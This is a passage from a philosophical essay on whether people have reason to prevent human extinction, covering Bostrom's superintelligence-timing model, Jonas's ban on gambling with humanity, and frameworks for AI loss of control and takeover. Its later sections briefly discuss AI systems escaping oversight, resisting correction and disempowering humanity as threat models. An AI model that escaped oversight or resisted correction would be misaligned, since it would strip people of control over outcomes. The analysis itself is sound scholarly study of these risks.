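| 1 in 100,000 | more than 50,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | more than 500,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | more than 500 million years |

Someone who could reduce the risk by one in a thousand should probably do that even if they expected civilisation to last only as long as the printing press has existed. If they could reduce it by only one in a billion, they would need to expect art to last longer than animals have had backbones. Most people don't know where they belong in this table. If 10,000 people spent their careers on the problem and together reduced the risk by one percentage point, each would reduce it by one in a million on average. A small donation would usually achieve far less.

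The table also assumes that the future produces art at the present rate and that art in the distant future counts as much as art today. If later civilisations produced a thousand times as much art each year, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would need only 500 years of that output. But if art is discounted by 1 per cent for each year of waiting, the entire future is worth only about 100 years of present art, however long it lasts. The art lover would then need to reduce the risk by about 1 in 250 to do better than the direct work. Leech says it is hard to specify the level of confidence and the discount rate at which his argument starts to hold.

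Other dangers matter too, because humanity might survive one catastrophe and die out in the next. With a constant 1 per cent chance of extinction each century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more years, and the art lover would need to reduce the present risk by more than 1 in 20,000. If the chance were 0.01 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last a hundred times longer, and a reduction a hundred times smaller would be enough. This is the effect behind Ord's argument. But when the risk is smaller, there is also less of it to remove, so the art lover might find even that smaller reduction harder to achieve.

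Whether people should work on preventing extinction also depends on what others are doing. One commenter suggested that many people ignore extinction because they trust others to deal with it and prefer to help their own communities. This is reasonable if others are dealing with it. Leech says that if organisations working on the problem had all the money they could use, most people could go back to promoting their own values directly. Perhaps a few art lovers should leave the arts to work on extinction, but if all of them did, there would be much less art to protect.

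Pummer suggests that reducing the risk is arguably the most important thing in the world, because trillions upon trillions of people could exist in the future. When readers objected, he said he had meant to defend only the claim that it is very important, and had left open how it compares with other things people could do. More people can agree with this weaker claim, but it gives less guidance. Soper makes the same complaint about theories of universal need in *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay on Doyal and Gough's book. The more such a theory keeps to basic goals, the fewer people it offends and the less it can help anyone make policy.

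The strongest version of the argument that survives these objections is that most views concerned with the human future give their holders some instrumental reason to prevent extinction, but the strength of that reason varies enormously. The monk might support an expensive programme to reduce the risk, unless trust in God made it seem unnecessary. An entrepreneur who plans to sell the company in ten years and retire has a much weaker reason, at least as far as the company is concerned. Both should favour a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice. But if the precaution would delay a profitable technology by twenty years, the entrepreneur could accept every step of Leech's argument and still vote against the precaution.

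## How the survival of the species differs from a person's own survival

A person's own survival fits Rawls's model of a primary good fairly well, because few plans succeed if the planner dies at the start. If an entrepreneur who plans to sell the company and retire died next month, most of the plan would fail. But the entrepreneur could complete the whole plan and die of old age a week before humanity died out. An argument that people need to stay alive therefore doesn't show that they need humanity to outlive them.

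### A public good whose beneficiaries are mostly absent

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude anyone from it. Humanity's survival meets both conditions. A government can refuse medicine to a dissident, but it cannot exclude the dissident from the benefits of humanity's survival. People can still argue about who should pay to protect humanity.

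People tend to contribute too little to a public good when each of them bears the full burden of a contribution and receives only a fraction of the benefit. Countries face the same problem, but self-interest can sometimes solve it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a state deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence while a rival makes the same decision. A purely selfish state does best to pause when the risk of catastrophe is above a certain threshold, which depends on the gap in capability between the two states. The risk could be large and still fall below that threshold, in which case the state has no selfish reason to pause.

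Sharing the burden of a precaution is harder between generations than between neighbours. Suppose a precaution would reduce the well-being of the people now alive by 10 units and bring 2 units to them and to each of the next 20 generations. The total benefit is 42 units, but the people now alive get only 2 of them. Neighbours can tax themselves or sign a contract to fund a shared flood barrier, but people who do not exist yet cannot do either. A government could borrow the money and leave later taxpayers to repay it. That works for an asteroid telescope, but not for postponing a medical treatment, because later generations cannot give years of life back to people who died waiting.

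Rawls dealt with a milder version of this problem. His just savings principle requires each generation to preserve the gains of culture and civilisation, maintain just institutions and put aside some capital for the next. The parties in the original position are contemporaries. If they cared only about themselves, they would agree to save nothing, because they cannot change whether earlier generations saved. In 1971, Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the parties feel goodwill towards their descendants. In *Political Liberalism*, he had them choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

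The later version can be adapted to risk. People today can ask how great a chance of extinction they would have wanted the governments of the 1960s to accept for the sake of winning the Cold War, and then keep to the same limit themselves. But the parties behind the veil of ignorance are all people who live at some time. If humanity ends in 2100 rather than in a million years, far fewer people will ever live, and no party represents those who would never be born. The parties would still want to prevent a violent end, since any of them might belong to the generation that suffers it, but they would have much less reason to prevent a peaceful one.

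Rawls's savings principle also lets net saving fall to zero once just institutions are secure, but the risk of extinction might need attention for as long as there are people. The principle also assumes that there will be a next generation.

### The person-affecting view

The person-affecting view holds that only effects on particular people matter, so those who never come to exist have no complaint. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a version that asks whether an act is open to objection from any particular person's self-interested point of view. A drowning stranger could object to a passer-by who did nothing, but if someone declines to press a button that would create a happy person called Eve, there is no Eve to object.

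The person-affecting view faces a problem when a choice affects which people will exist. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that Clare can conceive a child now who would have a disease and live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But the first child's life would probably be well worth living, and if Clare had waited that child would never have existed, so conceiving it now does not make it worse off. Large policies also affect which people will exist, because they change who meets whom and when couples have children. After a few generations, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to the policy, however badly it had turned out. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) uses a similar case to argue against every variety of the view.

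Despite this difficulty, the person-affecting view partly reflects how people regard their own deaths. A species survives by replacing its members, but a replacement is little comfort to the person who dies. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) points out that if only total welfare matters, the choice between longer lives for existing people and new lives for others depends on which produces more welfare. Most people asked to make way for a happier successor would think this reasoning left something out.

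### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom wrote some of the best-known arguments for protecting humanity's long-term future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead adopts the person-affecting view and counts only people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die each day.

His simplest model offers a choice between never launching superintelligence and launching it immediately. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (just over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.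 With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence left ageing unsolved and raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33 per cent. It rises again if life also gets better. With lives of 60 years that were twice as good as present ones, the threshold would be about 67 per cent.

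These are averages, and individuals would have very different thresholds. Suppose superintelligence gave everyone 20 extra years. A 90-year-old with 4 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 83 per cent, because a 17 per cent chance of living 24 years is worth about 4 years on average. A 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

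In reality people could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk of failure shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the present rate. The waits that maximise the life expectancy of people now alive are often short:

| Risk of failure if launched today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | Risk shrinks 10% a year | Risk shrinks 50% a year |
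|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 6.8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress on safety can favour an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little. With no progress, launching immediately would maximise life expectancy even at a 95 per cent risk. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

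Bostrom's formula also implies that, whenever waiting is worthwhile, it should end at the same level of risk, whatever the initial risk. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, that level is (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). When the risk shrinks by 10 per cent a year, this is about 19 per cent. Another year of safety work would then reduce the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of the people now alive would die during that year, and a launch would have saved most of them. These effects cancel out, so people now alive gain nothing from waiting longer. The species would still gain a great deal, because births replace the people who die in the meantime, whereas extinction is permanent.

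A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how much the best time to launch superintelligence changes if living people care a little about those who come after them. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about themselves would do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, lowering it to 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years. The chance of extinction would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, but about 24 per cent of the people now alive would die before the launch, compared with less than 2 per cent if they waited only eight months. The average sacrifice looks small, but it would fall mostly on the people who died during the wait.

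Several changes in assumptions lengthen the waits. A yearly discount of 3 per cent on future years of life raises the 8.1 months in the table to 2.6 years. People who value their nine-hundredth year less than their fiftieth should also wait longer. Bostrom considers a stronger version, the "full cup" view, on which a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects the view, arguing that people confuse age itself with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. People would also lose less by waiting if there were a treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence.

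Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest once there was a system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

The paper leaves out future generations and the moral status of digital minds, and he says it does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by driving development towards less scrupulous groups. Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said the 97 per cent figure does not mean such a risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise under the model's assumptions. He would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, he added, but he thinks it might be one component of a more plausible view.

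### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says that these disclaimers let Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion without having to defend it. He objects to leaving out future generations, whom he cares about. He also objects that the calculations measure people's well-being and largely ignore their preferences. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, because people who love their children want a later launch and people who love their parents want an earlier one. As Häggström points out, this covers only relatives who are already alive. A woman who wants her family to continue for centuries has a preference that the model does not include, even though she exists now.

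Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas whoever launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This objection does not depend on future people. Even if launching raised everyone's life expectancy, a person could reasonably resent a stranger gambling with their life. However, 170,000 people die each day without having consented to delaying superintelligence, so the objection is a stronger argument for deciding collectively than for any particular decision.

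The average in the model can also hide who benefits. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. In a world of 8 billion people, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and nearly everyone would bear the risk without living any longer. Another commenter objected that the model compares only long life and death, ignoring fates worse than death. Someone with no concern for the species could raise either objection.

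The difference between the two goods is clearest in a footnote where Bostrom writes that the risk of failure can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. A commenter pointed out that the second outcome would leave survivors who could rebuild, about 240 million of them at today's population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but humanity almost certainly ends in the first and probably continues in the second. Bostrom answered that people might still object to a lottery that involved killing, or to such unequal results, but both objections are about the people killed rather than the species.

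Much of the case for delaying AI depends on whether the survival of the species counts separately from the survival of its current members. According to *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, that case treats the costs to people now alive as negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects this reasoning and traces it to Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. Someone who cares only about living people can still support a delay when the risk is high and falling, but how long they should wait depends on death rates and the speed of research, not on future generations.

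It is unclear how much weight living people give to the survival of the species. One commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction "uniquely bad" when asked plainly. More people did so when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Another commenter predicted that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death.

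### Why a person might still need humanity to continue

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine a similar case, in which they live a normal lifespan but an asteroid destroys the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks most people would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher who expected results in 50 years would have little reason to continue, and a reformer might wonder whom the reforms would help.

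Part of the horror might come from the violent deaths of friends and children. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the human race has become infertile but everybody can live out a full life. He conjectures that many people would still sink into apathy and despair, and that even music and good food might give them less pleasure. We know that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and this does not paralyse us. If the prospect of having no successors would paralyse us, then in one respect the lives of strangers who do not yet exist matter more to us than our own survival.

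In replies published in the same book, Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf question how far the despair would spread. Frankfurt thinks that many things, including friendship and the enjoyment of music, would matter as much as before. Wolf suggests that people might recover from the shock and find value in caring for one another. Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about psychology, and it is probably more accurate for some people than for others. The monk who hopes the order will outlast its members has a lot to lose in an infertile world, but the retired entrepreneur might enjoy golf as much as before.

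To the extent that Scheffler is right, his argument supports the instrumental claim, although humanity's future is a condition for many present activities to be worth doing rather than a tool like money. He also suggests that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, which is closer to a claim about final value. The instrumental part of his argument has two limits. First, despair requires foresight, so an unexpected catastrophe would not spoil anyone's earlier enjoyment, although it would still make the cancer researcher's work futile. Second, few people worry about the death of the sun. People seem to need successors for a few generations, perhaps a few centuries, far less than the half a million years that the art lover needed before a one-in-a-million reduction in risk beat direct work.

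Bostrom's longer lives would also weaken the reason Scheffler offers. A researcher with 1,400 years left could expect to see the cure and would have less need of successors to complete the work. Scheffler thinks people value things partly because their time is limited, so he doubts that life without death would be an improvement, but someone with 1,400 years left would still have limited time.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017) that extinction would be wrong only because of its effects on people who exist. She uses Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone, and only reasons that bear on individual people count. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent many happy lives, destroy civilisation and rational life, cause people pain or early death,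 and leave the last people depressed or without meaning in what they do. She argues that the first fails because people who never exist cannot reject a principle, and the second because the loss of rational life is not in itself a loss to any individual. The other two succeed because they concern people who exist. On her account, if everyone freely chose not to have children and lived out their lives without distress, extinction would wrong nobody.

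Her argument is compatible with the instrumental claim but limits its scope. If Scheffler is right about the infertile world, the despair he describes falls under her fourth objection, so the living have a claim against anyone who would bring that world about. Her approach would also change how one reads Bostrom's model, because contractualists compare the complaints of individuals and do not add up years of life. A healthy 20-year-old whom an early launch might kill has a serious complaint, and so does a dying patient who could not survive the wait, but both would be complaining on their own behalf rather than the species'.

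In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick gives up the instrumental claim and argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, as many people think a language or an animal species is. Humans reason, respond to moral considerations, make art and know their own history, and Frick thinks the world would be poorer without any beings who did. Like defenders of the person-affecting view, he denies that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. Preserving something does not mean having as much of it as possible, so he can hope that there will always be people without hoping for trillions of them.

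Frick's argument explains better than any instrumental argument why 240 million survivors would be so much better than none. It also gives people a reason to care about the distant future that does not depend on their own projects, though it does not determine how many years of their own lives they should give up for it. Hans Jonas went further and held that there is a duty to ensure that humanity exists. But accepting Frick's argument means taking a position on what is worth having in the world, which is part of a conception of the good. The monk may believe that only God has that kind of value, and the entrepreneur may never have thought about it. Until they accept that position, Frick's argument gives neither of them a reason to care about humanity's survival.

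## Hans Jonas and the duty that humanity continue to exist

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued that people have a duty to protect humanity's survival, whether or not it serves their own aims. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he bases this duty on metaphysics, the study of what exists and its nature, rather than on religion. If his argument works, the duty holds even for people whose own plans will be finished long before humanity is.

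### What technology changed

Jonas's earlier essay *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) begins with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In the chorus's world, people plough the earth and fish the sea without exhausting either, and nature stays the same while cities rise and fall. Jonas thinks all earlier ethics took this for granted. Maxims such as "Love thy neighbor as thyself" concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with one another directly. People needed no science to follow such maxims, and nobody held them responsible for remote effects they had not intended.

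The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over time and often cannot be undone. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, notes that Jonas worried less about nuclear war, which ordinary fear might prevent, than about a gradual catastrophe from growing production, consumption and population. No single farmer or driver causes such a disaster, so Jonas addresses his new rule to public policy rather than private conduct. He adds that people now have a duty to find out what their technology will do, and to admit when they cannot.

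Jonas's rule is to act so that the effects of one's action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also words it as "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He contrasts this with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could consistently will everyone to follow. Jonas argues that a generation could use up the world for its own happiness without violating Kant's rule, because the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction. A Kantian might answer that "everyone" includes earlier generations, and that if they had used up the world, the present one would not be here to do the same. But Jonas is surely right, contrary to Hou and Green, that the idea of extinction is not itself contradictory. He concludes that logic alone cannot establish the duty, and he looks for its basis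 in the nature of living things.

### From living things to a duty

Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, reconstructs the central argument of the book. In simplified form it runs as follows:

1. Living things have purposes. Even the simplest organism takes in food and so acts to keep itself alive.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, even though particular purposes may be bad.
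3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist, whether or not anyone wants it to.
4. When something that ought to exist comes under a person's power, that person has a duty to look after it.
5. Technology has brought the existence of humanity under human power, so people now have a duty to preserve it.

Jonas first argues that purpose in some form, usually without consciousness, runs through nature. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, he reasons that this must be so because people plainly have purposes and evolved from simpler organisms. He counts only things whose purposes are their own, such as a beetle trying to stay alive, and excludes things like clocks, whose purpose of telling the time belongs to the clockmaker.

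Jonas's model for the fourth step is a parent with a newborn child. The baby can offer nothing in return and will soon die if nobody cares for it. He thinks anyone who sees the baby can tell that someone must care for it. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes his phrase "Look and you know". Rawls, by contrast, pictured society as a cooperative venture that benefits all its members. Future generations can do nothing for the present one, so Jonas needs a duty that does not depend on getting anything back, and the duty to care for a newborn is a convincing example.

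But a duty to feed a newborn who already exists doesn't imply a duty to have children. Jonas answers that people owe the duty to continue humanity's existence to what he calls the "Idea of Man", not to any future individual. Humans are the only beings known to be capable of taking responsibility for others. If they died out, responsibility would disappear from the world, and he holds that people's first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible. According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, this is also why he puts humanity ahead of other species, although they have purposes too.

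Tiarsmith points out that this kind of duty avoids the non-identity problem. A policy that ended humanity in 200 years would violate the duty even if everyone born in the meantime owed their existence to the policy and was glad to be alive.

### Weak points in the derivation

Many philosophers hold that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. Jonas replies that this is true only if nature contains no value, which is a metaphysical assumption and not a scientific discovery. The reply is fair, but it shows only that nature might contain value. Tiarsmith objects that nature makes good and evil actions equally possible, so we cannot use it to tell them apart. A tapeworm strives to stay alive just as a child does, and it is hard to see why this striving should make the world better in either case unless one already thinks life is good.

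Jonas believes that people grasp the second step by intuition, and that anyone who denies it ends up in a paradox. His example is someone who seeks nirvana, understood as liberation from all purposes, and so makes that liberation a purpose. But aiming at a state in which one no longer aims at anything is not paradoxical, since people do it whenever they lie down to sleep. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas concedes that this step "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Jonas therefore offers no reason to a person who does not share the preference.

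The argument may also imply more than Jonas wanted. Tiarsmith observes that if the capacity to have purposes is good in itself wherever it occurs, every living thing within human power has a claim to human care. Jonas welcomed some of this, and thought that people should stop killing the great whales even if that required some sacrifice. He presumably did not want to protect the bacteria that cause cholera in the same way. Ranking humans first because they alone can be responsible solves part of the problem but raises another, since human extinction would remove the whales' hunters as well as their protectors.

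*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility when they see a newborn, and that even one such person would show that the theory is not universally valid. This standard is too strict, because a thief who feels no guilt still ought not to steal, and a person who feels nothing for an abandoned baby still ought to pick it up. A more serious problem is that the example of the newborn supports a duty to care for children who already exist, while the duty to keep the species going depends on the claim about responsibility.

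Tiarsmith judges Jonas's derivation untenable but tries to defend the duty another way. He argues that if any moral principle is binding, people cannot be indifferent to whether anyone will exist to follow it, so the principle must include a duty to preserve the conditions for its own existence. He also raises a puzzle for theories like Rawls's, which cover what people owe to later generations but not whether there should be any. Under such a theory, a generation does wrong if it leaves its descendants a ruined world, but apparently not if it ruins the world so thoroughly that it has no descendants.

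The puzzle is a good one, though Finneron-Burns could still condemn the second generation for what it did to the last people alive. The general principle is less convincing. People ought to keep their promises, but it does not follow that they must make sure someone goes on making promises. The second duty follows only if a world with promises is better than one without them, which is again a view about what is worth having in the world.

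### A duty that does not depend on what people want

Jonas holds that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. He argues that the bare possibility of value makes a world better than nothing, although only a world that exists can contain anything bad. Leech's art lover, by contrast, has a reason to protect humanity only as long as the future seems likely to contain more of what they value than of what they deplore. Jonas also goes further than Frick, who thinks humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, because Jonas makes preserving it an obligation that overrides any judgement about how well people's lives are going. Someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering will find Jonas's view unacceptable.

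De Oliveira (2025) explains in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* that, for Jonas, the duty is to protect both the physical survival of the species and the "integrity of his essence", by which he means above all people's freedom and capacity for responsibility. In the 1973 essay, Jonas imagines schools that give children drugs to make them eager to learn, and governments that use electrical brain stimulation to calm aggression. He thinks each such shortcut would move people a step from "responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems", even if everyone consented and there were no side effects.

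Jonas therefore links survival to agency in one argument, whereas MacAskill's framework leaves open whether humans must keep the final say. But this agency is not quite the same as human control, because a disempowered population could still exercise responsibility every day by raising children and looking after sick neighbours. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, reports that for Jonas the extent of people's power determines the extent of their responsibility. On that view, people who handed over their power would also give up much of their responsibility. Jonas would probably count this as a loss, but he does not show that genuine human life would be lost.

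He also has to say which should take priority if survival and genuine life conflict. In a passage quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), he writes that "the existence of mankind comes first", whether or not its record deserves it. His reason, in a phrase quoted by Chernilo, is to "keep open the horizon of possibilities". People who had become passive and manipulated might recover, or their grandchildren might, but an extinct species cannot. This is a good reason to put survival first as long as recovery remains possible, but it would no longer apply if people had permanently lost the capacity for responsibility.

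### Fear as a guide

Jonas calls his method for thinking about the distant future a "heuristics of fear", meaning that it uses fear as an aid to discovery. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes his reason: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Someone may never have thought about the right to appeal to a human judge until they imagine a court in which nobody can overrule the software. They learn from their alarm that they value something they had taken for granted. This works however unlikely such a court is.

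People feel little for strangers who will live centuries from now, and Jonas thinks they have a duty to imagine what might happen to those strangers and to let the thought affect them. Dinneen describes this as an educated fear. It differs from the fear of a violent death on which Hobbes relied, which comes without effort.

Jonas also draws a rule for policy from it. Because the stakes are so high and predictions so poor, decision-makers should give forecasts of disaster more weight than forecasts of success. (He never uses the term "precautionary principle", but Bertrand (2019) cites a scholar who credits him with formulating it.)

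Jonas's rule of giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones works best when only one option has a frightening forecast. With advanced AI there are several such forecasts. A misaligned system could kill everyone, but so could an engineered disease that a well-designed AI system would have stopped. The rule does not help anyone choose between options when the forecasts for both are bad.

### The ban on gambling with humanity

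Jonas's strictest conclusion is that nobody may ever stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" on the outcome of an action. People often risk their own lives and cannot avoid some risks to other people's, but he thinks no one is entitled to bet all of humanity, even in the hope of a better life. According to a summary in TheCollector, a popular magazine, Jonas holds that people who stake everything for the sake of progress act more from arrogance than from necessity.

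In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive gain from launching superintelligence even at a very high risk of failure. Jonas's ban would exclude the launch even at a far lower risk, because however many years the living might gain, they would be staking something that is not theirs. Jonas was also unsure whether much longer lives would be worth having. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argues that if people stopped dying they would also have to stop having children, and the world would lose the young, who see everything for the first time. He says that he is only raising the question, though he admits to a "noticeable bias".

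Inaction can be risky as well. Suppose that building a certain AI system carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, while never building it carries a 15 per cent risk, because the system would help to prevent wars and pandemics. There are at least three ways to apply the ban:

| What the ban covers | What it implies here |
|---|---|
| Only risks that people create by acting | Do not build, although humanity is then in more danger |
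| Risks from acting and from failing to act | Both options are forbidden |
| Any avoidable increase in the total risk | Build, because 10 per cent is less than 15 |

The third reading is the most sensible. The contrast between arrogance and necessity supports it, because people who gamble to save humanity are not gambling on a better life. But this reading turns the ban into an instruction to minimise the risk of extinction, which requires the kind of estimates that Jonas thought nobody could make reliably. The instruction can also be very demanding. It would forbid a cure for ageing that raised the total risk by one in a billion, however many people the cure would save.

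Jonas's ban is most useful when waiting is fairly safe. A company that wants to release a dangerous system a year early to beat its competitors cannot plausibly plead necessity if the delay would cost it only money. It might argue that a more reckless competitor will otherwise build the system first, and that its own release therefore makes everyone safer. If this were true, the release might be permissible, but Jonas provides no test for judging such a claim.

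Jonas's ban also creates a problem when protecting humanity's existence puts its essence at risk, because it covers both. If governments could lower the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by permanently giving up their power to overrule an AI system, they would make humanity's existence safer but risk part of what Jonas means by its essence. The ban rules out both this gamble and the gamble of accepting the higher extinction risk, and it does not rank them.

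Some critics think Jonas was too willing to make a trade of this kind. Dinneen discusses passages in which Jonas considers whether a benevolent tyranny, perhaps supported by a "noble lie" to the public, might be needed to prevent ecological disaster. Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the lie a self-contradictory solution, since it would impose by coercion a responsibility that ought to arise from freedom. Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages as a use of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into changing their habits voluntarily while they still can. Even if that was his intention, the objection is strong against anyone who would actually try it, because a government that treated people as unfit for responsibility in order to save them would damage what, on Jonas's account, makes them worth saving.

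### Jonas without the metaphysics

Recent writers who apply Jonas to AI differ in how much of his philosophy they keep. De Oliveira, who is mainly concerned with genetic engineering, thinks one of the greatest dangers is that machines will come to control what people are, and so diminish their freedom. He keeps Jonas's foundation and argues that meeting this challenge requires an ethics based on an account of being. The article in TheCollector approaches AI through Jonas's ban on total stakes. A reader can agree that no company should bet humanity on a product without having any opinion about purposes in nature.

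Jonas offers some support for accepting his caution without its foundation in nature. According to Chernilo, he thought that disagreements about the nature of life or of humanity mattered less than the practical demands of the time. People could agree that humanity should continue without first settling what it should become. Chernilo finds Jonas's direct appeal to nature somewhat naive, even troubling. That foundation is also no better than a theology as common ground. The monk already has a different account of why life is good, and the entrepreneur may think that biology has no bearing on the question.

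The monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur could all sign a statement that nobody should gamble with humanity and that the future should stay open. But each would have to justify it by their own aims, so the statement would have no more authority than the instrumental argument. A person who did not care what happened after their death could decline to sign, and this is the person Jonas wanted to bind.

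Jonas gives humanity its special place because humans are the only beings *known* to be capable of responsibility. If an AI system could recognise that a newborn or a whale needed protection, and could hold itself to providing it, responsibility would no longer depend on human survival. Jonas could reply that an organism has purposes of its own because it must constantly act to stay alive, whereas a machine, like a clock, has only the purposes its makers gave it. Whether or not that reply is correct, it depends on his philosophy of nature. Writers who adopt his caution without that philosophy need another reason to think that the responsible beings of the future must be human.

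## Human control as a means to many ends

People can want a say in what happens to them whatever their philosophy of nature. Control over their own affairs would help a monk, a socialist and an entrepreneur, and would still help if their aims changed. Control therefore seems a better example of a primary good than the survival of the species, which some aims require for only a few decades. But people can have control over very different things, and one person's control can reduce another's.

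### Control over AI and control over outcomes

Discussions of "loss of control" usually concern AI systems, which might escape oversight or resist correction. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people ultimately care about something else, such as a reliable supply of food. A farmer who controls every field can still go hungry if they don't know how to cook. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not have won reliably.

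People can have control over AI without having control over outcomes, or the reverse. A government might have an off switch for every AI system in the country but not dare to use it, because the hospitals and the power grid would fail. The people of a port city might be unable to correct the AI system that runs the docks but still receive everything they order, at least while the system keeps working. AI can also reduce people's control without gaining any itself. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges in these courts would find it harder to tell who was guilty, even though no AI system would be deciding the cases.

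Control over outcomes might be useful for almost any aim. An off switch matters because it helps people get the outcomes they want and correct mistakes.

Chin and colleagues add that anyone making a claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. A person may run their own household in a country whose government ignores them. Humanity has no central authority and no agreed aims, but it sometimes acts as if it had both. When scientists found that industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals, and the layer has gradually recovered. Most people alive at the time took no part in that decision, so humanity can control something even when most of its members have almost no influence over it.

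The opposite of control also takes several forms. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- Domination is illegitimate power over someone else. A basketball coach who decides the training schedule with the team's consent has power over the players but does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, for example by finding food, shelter and friends.
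- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

These can occur separately:

| Situation | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator rules through obedient AI | Yes, of nearly everyone | Depends on the dictator | No, since a human decides |
| AI systems make all major decisions and keep people comfortable | Plausibly, if people cannot hold them to account | No | Yes |
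| AI companies outbid ordinary people for land and energy | Not necessarily | Yes, if the shortage is severe | Not necessarily |

The first row matters most for the argument because Bales counts even the "dictatorial whims of a single human" as a form of human influence over civilisation. A dictator could therefore sincerely campaign against the disenfranchisement of humanity without sharing control with anyone.

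### Why one person's control can be another's loss

Unlike humanity's survival, which is a public good, control is often rivalrous, so one person's share leaves less for others, as when a dictator takes power from everyone else. If an entrepreneur wants to close a factory and the workers want to keep it open, only one side can get its way.

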